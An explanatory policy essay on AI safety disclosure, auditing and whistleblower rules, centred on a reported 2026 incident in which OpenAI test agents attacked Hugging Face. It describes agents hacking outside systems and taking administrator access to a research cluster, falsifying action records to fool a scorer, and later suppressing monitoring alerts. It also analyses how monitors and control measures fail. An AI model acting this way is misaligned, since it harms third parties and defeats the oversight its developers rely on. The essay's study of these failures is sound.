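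Nuclear weapons are the most alarming of the four examples, and the one the two groups had previously written least about. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not cover military AI. The AI Futures Project noted that the US Defense Department had signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025, but did not know what the department would use the systems for.

In a footnote to point 7, the AI 2027 authors say it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned, adequately controlled, or both. They add that nobody is close to that level of assurance. They therefore treat point 7 as a rule for the present, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control.

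The footnote doesn't explain what would count as rigorous. Passing today's evaluations can't be enough if they often miss misalignment. The evidence would have to be something a system couldn't fake by behaving well during a test, and interpretability research might one day provide it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran thousands of agents without the full safeguards of its public products, but meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution.

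Many of the agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already get the answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

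The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This is uncomfortably close to the signatories' example of AI controlling a data centre. Nobody had granted the agents that access, so a rule about what people *allow* AI to control would not have been enough to prevent this. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

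*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

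### A failure of security or of alignment?

Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that industry critics blamed lax security, while others feared that agents might break away and pursue their own agenda. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" because investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may overlook management's decisions and end up defending the company.

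Much of what OpenAI found supports the critics. Its staff had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't grasp the significance. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

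In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander argues that the incident was a clear case of misalignment. He concedes that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had removed some guardrails. But he thinks the agents pursued success in ways their developer didn't intend, much as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. He wrote in July, when people thought the agents were trying to get an answer key, but the later finding about the scorer fits his argument just as well.

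The agents' reasoning supports him on another point, because some of them recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead. One stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Kokotajlo says the models had apparently undergone some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations, which is the kind of failure that point 6 describes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

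The agents attacked because they were misaligned and succeeded because they were poorly controlled. OpenAI found that giving the models ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software made them over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a similar test. That result involves both control and alignment, because part of the setup is a safeguard outside the model, but the instructions help only if the model tends to follow them.

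In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that an extra dollar would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they don't consider control a solved problem, and they want companies to invest in it and to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

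"AI as Normal Technology" had also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would, in the real world, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". OpenAI's agents were ineffective in one sense, as they spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores, but they were still dangerous to Hugging Face.

Shutting down an AI agent after its first failed attempt to get past its safeguards can greatly reduce its chance of succeeding. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an agent that can make a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If someone shuts it down after the first failure, its chance is 0.1%. OpenAI gave its agents time to keep trying. The AI 2027 authors worry about a system good enough to choose the attempt that will work, because there may then be no earlier failure for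 anyone to respond to.

Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, given the right investment and policy. They note that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Kokotajlo expects later systems to be harder to catch because they will more often detect when people are testing them, reveal less in their written reasoning, and be better at hacking the systems that record what they do.

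Wijk and colleagues found early signs of the last of these. At least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning. Monitoring would have worked well against agents like these, but much less well against agents that left no record of their plans or actions.

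## Which disclosure, auditing and whistleblower rules do both endorse, and which are in force?

Outsiders know how OpenAI's agents behaved in July 2026 because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI then chose to publish its findings and let in independent investigators. Point 8 of the joint statement would make this kind of openness routine. In the text that Asterisk published, the signatories ask for disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits, reports on why developers believe their systems are safe, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbors for outside researchers. They write that developers should be "required" to disclose their safety measures, but don't say whether the law should compel the audits and reports. In point 11, they also ask that the public learn of safety incidents quickly.

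### Where the measures came from

Kokotajlo had written with an opponent before. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, a policy researcher, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME magazine. They had taken opposite sides over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a few weeks earlier. But they agreed that the public knew too little about what the leading companies were building, and they made four proposals:

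- A company should tell the public when it first sees a major new capability in one of its models, even if it hasn't released the model.
- It should publish the goals and rules that it tries to train into its models.
- It should publish its safety cases, meaning its arguments for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe, so that other scientists can criticise them.
- The law should protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

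The joint statement includes all four measures on Kokotajlo and Ball's list. Point 8 covers safety cases and whistleblower protections, and point 11 covers disclosure of capabilities and training goals. Kokotajlo and Ball's list does not include audits or safe harbors.

Kapoor and Narayanan had worked on safe harbors since at least March 2024, when they co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which looks like misuse and often breaks the company's terms of service. The company may close the researcher's account, and the researcher can't rule out a lawsuit.

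Longpre and colleagues propose that companies protect people who test their models in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Companies would offer them a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. A university or another independent body could vet the researchers, so that companies wouldn't choose who evaluates them.

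*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a follow-up from March 2025, added a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan were again co-authors, as was Carlini, who later wrote the first draft of the joint statement.

### What each measure is for

A company that discloses its safety measures tells the public which dangers it tests for, what result would make it hold a model back, and how it protects the model from theft. Without this information, customers and regulators can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one. Narayanan and Kapoor think it helps people decide where to use a product and how closely to supervise it. AI 2027 is more concerned with models that a company uses only for its own research. Customers never see such a model, so the company's disclosures may be the only public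 evidence of what the model can do.

A company also has to argue in its safety report that its safeguards are enough, since it could truthfully list a dozen without explaining why they suffice. If the company argues that a model can't help anyone attack a power grid because the model failed every hacking test, readers can ask how hard the tests were and whether the model performed as well as it could. Readers who share the AI 2027 authors' fears would focus on the second question, since they expect future models to behave differently when they detect a test. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends heavily on how people use a model, so to satisfy them a report would also have to cover the product and its users.

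Without independent audits, companies evaluate their own systems. The signatories want auditors to evaluate systems during training and at the end of it. The timing matters most to the AI 2027 side, because in their scenario Agent-4 does its damage while working inside OpenBrain, and an audit just before public release would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor count auditing among the ordinary methods of control, and an audit before release would catch more of the problems they worry about than of those in AI 2027.

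Whistleblowers tell a government, or their own managers, what their company would prefer to keep quiet. In other industries they uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, according to research cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo faced pressure to stay silent when he left OpenAI in 2024, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put at risk shares he had already earned, worth roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, or about 85% of his family's net worth. That May, after Vox reported on the exit agreements, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

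The next month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous reporting, support a culture of open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and not punish employees who share confidential information about risks. In *AI 2027*, an insider leaks a memo to a newspaper, and the public learns that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor can want the same protection for whistleblowers without expecting that scenario, because an employee may also be the first to know that a product already on sale is failing.

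Safe harbors let outside researchers test a company's models, including researchers the company may not want. They suit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than AI 2027's, because outsiders can usually test only what a company has released. Safe harbors would have done little to expose Agent-4 in AI 2027's scenario. But more testers will try more things, which should help catch some of the misalignment that companies' own evaluations miss.

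Companies send incident reports to governments, and these reports are useful under either forecast because they can reveal both faulty products and early losses of control. Other companies can also learn from one company's accident, and officials can see patterns that no single company would notice.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover part of this list. California was the first US state to act, with *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect at the start of 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google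 signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

In early December 2026 the measures stood as follows.

| Measure | California: SB 53, in force | New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU: AI Act and code, in force | US federal law and company practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety measures | Public safety framework, reviewed yearly | Same | Framework goes to the EU's AI Office | No general federal duty |
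| Reports on why a system is safe | Public summaries of risk assessments at each release | Same | Detailed report goes to the AI Office | No general federal duty |
| Independent audits | None required | None required | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators voluntarily |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff who report catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53 | None in the Act, but state employment law covers public dangers | Staff who report breaches of the AI Act; signatories promise more | AI Whistleblower Protection Act pending |
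| Safe harbors | None | None | Signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules | None in federal law |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No general federal duty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | – |

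SB 53 covers "frontier developers", those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and report how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This last duty comes closest to what the AI 2027 authors want, because it covers models that the public can't use. The EU's rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

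The California Legislature defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

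A company can make its framework as strict or as lax as it likes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed these risks. But a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. Competition could lead companies to promise more if customers and journalists read the frameworks, which is one reason for making them public.

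New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but considered it too vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

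New York goes further in supervising companies. It is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, and large developers pay for that office. Each large developer must file a statement every two years identifying its owners and people officials can contact, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This resembles registration, since the company has to identify itself but doesn't need the state's approval for a model.

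### The missing audits

Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory audits and dropped them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's bill also required outside auditors when it was introduced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final texts require a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

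The signatories want auditors to evaluate whether the AI system itself is safe. Even the abandoned Californian audit would have checked only whether a company followed its own safety protocol, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed every year with an unsafe system.

The EU code comes closer, because signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search. The results go into a report in which the company has to justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable. This is close to the safety case that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed, except that the full version goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so outside scientists can't criticise the full argument.

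### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face attack?

California's duty to report incidents covers four situations. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. The third is harm from one of the catastrophic risks described above. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

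The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and no known damage anywhere near $1 billion, so it would probably count only as the fourth kind of incident. It might not count even as that, because OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, not to get around the company's monitoring, and that a hacking test shows little about the risk of catastrophe. The agents' break-in at one of OpenAI's research clusters would make the second argument harder to defend. Still, the best-known AI safety incident so far may not have been reportable under California's definition, which New York copied.

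A later episode seems to fit better. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were working inside the company, not in a test designed to make them misbehave. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites the disclosure in his lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack. An official would still have to decide whether the agents used deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

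The public would have trouble finding out whether a company had reported such an episode, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027. These arrangements protect sensitive details, but they fall well short of point 11, in which the signatories want information about incidents to flow quickly "to the public".

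Reporting deadlines matter less here than how the rules define what starts them. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. Had the rules applied, it would have met all three deadlines: 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 4 August in California. But OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warning signs, and a deadline doesn't start until a company recognises an incident. New York tries to reduce this problem by starting the deadline once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

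The American penalties are small relative to the companies' annual revenue, which Ganz and Koch note is often above $5 billion. At that level, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than two hours' revenue, while the EU could fine a company $150 million. Both states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalty clauses mention only large ones.

Bonta's lawsuit shows that state officials have other tools. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its practices are a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from this conduct. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the dispute. The case suggests that compulsory disclosure could also help prosecutors,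 who can compare a company's published safety statements with its conduct, though neither group stresses this benefit.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to the audits in point 8 has come from the companies themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

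OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These arrangements meet one of the signatories' demands better than any American law does, because the evaluators can observe a company while it is still training and using unreleased models. But no American law requires either company to continue them. A bank can't dismiss its examiners or negotiate which accounts they see, and its examiners report to an agency that can punish it, while METR can only publish its findings.

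The power to redact could also matter more than it seems, as METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic showed. SB 53 requires a company that redacts a document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. These rules cover only documents that the company publishes to comply with the law, not an evaluator's report. A legislature could extend them to such reports with little added burden, which would at least let officials inspect the redacted evidence later.

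### When a danger breaks no law

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. This works in banking, where detailed rules define fraud, but works badly in AI, where much of what worries employees is legal. The *Right to Warn* signatories raised this problem in 2024.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) illustrate the gap with an invented case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a model that beats its rivals. Its safety staff find that, with a little effort, a user can get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that employees consider easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. It then fires an employee who reported the real results to a government agency in confidence.

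It is unclear whether the company has broken any law. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but the employee has to decide whether to report before one happens. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, the most important protection for staff at the leading companies was California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only reports of legal violations. The employee might therefore have had no remedy, and someone who foresaw this might have kept quiet.

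SB 53 helps this employee in two ways, but both have limits. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger has to result from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and tens of millions of dollars in damage is less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. So the employee would have to show that the attacks could plausibly injure more than 50 people seriously, perhaps by shutting down hospitals. This protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who merely overheard the safety team would not qualify.

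SB 53 also makes some previously legal conduct illegal. A frontier developer may no longer make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large frontier developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. An employee who reports such a statement is reporting a violation of law, so the general statute protects the engineer as well as the safety team. In the invented case, though, the lie may concern a risk too small to count as catastrophic. The employee would then need to show that the company had misled people about its framework or failed to follow it.

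For employees who qualify, SB 53's protections are fairly strong. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but oddly not to the Office of Emergency Services, where companies report their incidents.

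The same employee would be better protected in New York. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general employment law protects reports of dangers to public health and safety, and Ganz and Koch recommend that law as the model for other states. In Europe, the law protects staff who report breaches of the AI Act, and companies that signed the code have also promised not to punish anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

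The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. bill, would close most of the gap nationally. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that might let a foreign government steal a model. A company that retaliated could owe the employee double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The same standard of danger has applied to federal employees for decades, and railway workers have a similar protection for reporting hazards.

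The bill protects only reports made within the company or to suitable government officials. This reduces the risk, which some employers might raise, that a disgruntled employee would use such a broad standard to call an ordinary disagreement a danger and give trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold think the bill probably would not cover reports of highly speculative future harms, which could be a problem for employees whose fears resemble the later chapters of *AI 2027*.

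California's threshold suits the sudden disasters that AI 2027 warns of. But many of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor expect come from flawed products that hurt a few people at a time in many places. A medical tool like the sepsis detector described earlier could fail thousands of patients without injuring 50 in one incident, so SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks would not apply even if a frontier model powered the tool. The federal standard could cover both kinds of danger, so it is a better basis for agreement between the two groups.

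### What the federal bill would leave out

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support the bill but find three gaps in it and in similar proposals. The first is that companies could still ask employees to sign secrecy agreements. The bill would make these unenforceable against whistleblowers, but many employees would obey them because they didn't know they were void. Financial regulation makes it an offence to impose such an agreement, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already forbids developers to enter into contracts that would prevent the safety staff it covers from making a protected report.

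The bill also leaves out unpaid researchers and invited testers, whom a company can punish by closing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues wanted safe harbors to solve this problem. The signatories were right to list safe harbors separately from whistleblower protection, because a law against unfair dismissal can't help someone who was never an employee.

The third gap concerns pay, because staff at the leading companies receive much of it in shares. In a private company, they often can't sell those shares without the company's cooperation. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that taking back shares counts as retaliation. Ganz and Koch add that many employees are not US citizens and could lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs, and recommend letting them stay temporarily while a claim proceeds.

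Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have protected Kokotajlo for publicly criticising his former employer, nor would they protect the insider in *AI 2027* who leaks a memo to a newspaper. Ganz and Koch don't recommend changing this, because protection for public disclosures would be unprecedented in the United States. The system therefore depends on officials being able to understand the warnings they receive and willing to act on them, which is partly why the signatories also want governments to build technical expertise.

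### Has the federal government acted?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that "we are yet to see concrete federal action" even on measures that people with opposed views of AI support, such as transparency, auditing and safe harbors. In early December 2026, this still appears to be true of all three. Whistleblower protection, which they didn't mention in that complaint, has advanced further but hasn't become federal law.

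The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and it was still there in June 2026. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. More than 20 organisations signed a letter supporting the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, so a lack of outside support doesn't explain the delay. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The draft of a broader bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, also protects whistleblowers. There is no sign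 that Congress has enacted any of these.

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bill from October, which is close to point 8, would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would cover several leading companies, but only as suppliers to the military, and it has not become law.

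Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the lack of progress to the federal government's weakness at ordinary policymaking. They argue that decades of accumulated procedure have given too many people the power to block a measure, and that building resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. The first argument fits the measures in point 8 well, but the second fits less well because a whistleblower law needs no new programme and requires almost nothing of a company that doesn't retaliate. If Congress can't pass the least demanding measure on the list in a year and a half, with sponsors from both parties, harder ones such as compulsory audits will probably take much longer.

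For now, Americans depend mostly on California law to make AI companies disclose information. California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, and anyone in the country can read the frameworks that companies publish. But federal law can override SB 53, so a weak federal statute could leave the public with less information than it has today.

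## How could anyone tell early which future is arriving?

When the law requires little disclosure, a government has to find out for itself what AI companies are doing, and it needs people who can understand the information. Under point 9 of the joint statement, as published in Asterisk, governments would build enough expertise to track both what AI can do and how widely people use it. They could then evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake, and coordinate defences that an AI company can't put in place itself. For example, if a model became much better at finding software flaws, hospitals and power companies would have to install the fixes. In point 11, the signatories ask officials to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, "or anything remotely similar".

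### Why look for something you don't expect?

AI 2027 predicts an intelligence explosion, so it recommends that governments look for one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to an explosion, but one would make their forecast less likely to be right, so they also have reason to want to know whether it has begun. A search that found no explosion would be useful to them too. If a company automated nearly all its research and its progress barely sped up, that would be good evidence for their view.

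Secrecy would also undermine the approach in AI as Normal Technology, which relies on the delay between a new capability and its widespread use to give institutions time to adapt. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before anyone outside learns about it. At the usual pace, outsiders are six months behind. If progress doubles in speed, they miss what used to be a year of progress in those six months, and at ten times the speed they miss five years. Banks and hospitals would then have to adapt all at once, even if progress had not been fast enough to count as an explosion.

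### What should companies tell outsiders?

The signatories want the public to get five kinds of information quickly. They don't explain what each would reveal, but some of it is fairly easy to infer.

| Information | What an outsider could infer | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trends | Whether progress is speeding up, and whether internal models are pulling ahead of released ones | Weakness at work that tests don't measure |
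| Rules and limits given to models | What the company wants its models to do, and whose instructions they put first | Whether the models follow the rules |
| Alignment and control techniques | Whether safeguards are keeping up with capabilities | How well the techniques work under pressure |
| Safety incidents | How models get past safeguards, and how soon the company notices | Incidents that nobody noticed |
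| Evaluation results | Which dangerous tasks a model can do before the public gets it | Abilities that a model hides or testers fail to bring out |

Fist and colleagues suggest measures that would give a more direct warning of self-improvement. Companies would report how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and by people, how often people review the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. If AI designed 90% of a company's experiments and staff reviewed few of them, AI would be replacing people in the research even if benchmark scores were rising at the usual rate. US law requires companies to publish almost none of this.

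Disclosure could help competitors, including Chinese ones, but Fist and colleagues consider this problem manageable because most leading companies probably already know the industry's general trends. They would let companies withhold details of new breakthroughs.

Outsiders can already disagree even about whether AI progress is accelerating. In August 2026, Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. Someone without access to Anthropic's internal models would have had trouble deciding between the two results.

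Two federal bills would require AI companies to tell the government more about their internal models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would make a company report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This comes close to a legal requirement to report the event in point 11. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. Neither had become law when Fist and colleagues described them in August, and both would send these reports to the government and not to the public, as the signatories want. In January 2024 the government had already used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to collect information from AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to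 make such reporting regular, but never finalised it.

### What can governments inspect now?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that should do most of this work, is small and has no permanent leader. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

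It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order had required the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence". That requirement is probably the reason for the new name.

CAISSI depends largely on companies' cooperation. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

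Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Fist and colleagues wanted CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to be autonomous, which they considered more important than its size. The new arrangement may give it access to the White House but reduce its autonomy.

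NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Fist and colleagues recommend three times that, $84 million, and 184 staff, some of them working inside AI companies. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can more easily rename, redirect or close the centre.

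The US government may know more than CAISSI publishes. An executive order created a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities, and the government will choose "trusted partners" who get early access to new models, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) explains. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Some public work continues through partners. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first test from Scale's partnership with CAISSI. Classified assessments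 could satisfy point 9 but not point 11, because the public would learn nothing from them.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. It runs its own tests of leading models and has reported that agents misbehaved during one of them. The European Commission has legal powers that CAISSI lacks. It can fine developers, demand documents from them and evaluate a model itself. A government needs both legal powers and technical expertise, since a right to inspect a model is of little use without people who know what to look for.

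### What would the AI Futures Project do first?

Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes steps for the US government to take within two or three years. The AI Futures Project published it as a guest post in late 2025. It isn't the project's official position, but most of the staff tentatively agree with it.

Marsh describes four ways that AGI development might go. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for alignment research. In Plans C and D, companies race to build AGI, and the plans differ in whether the leading companies take alignment seriously. Marsh considers C and D the most likely and A the least likely but by far the safest, and recommends measures that would keep A possible.

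The first is for the government to understand what is happening. Marsh thinks only a handful of people across all three branches understood it in 2025. Congress could set up a two-year Joint Select Committee on AGI, made up of the best-informed members of both houses. It would have its own staff, hear classified evidence and have the power to subpoena company leaders. Marsh favors Congress partly because its members hold many different views and don't all leave when a president does, which makes it harder for one faction to control what the government knows.

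The executive branch would also hire more experts or borrow them from universities and nonprofits. Marsh expects low pay and burdensome management to deter many of them, and warns that a government that hired only people who shared its views would think less clearly about AI. A more expert government might also pass worse regulations or try to seize control of the industry, but Marsh considers this a minor drawback.

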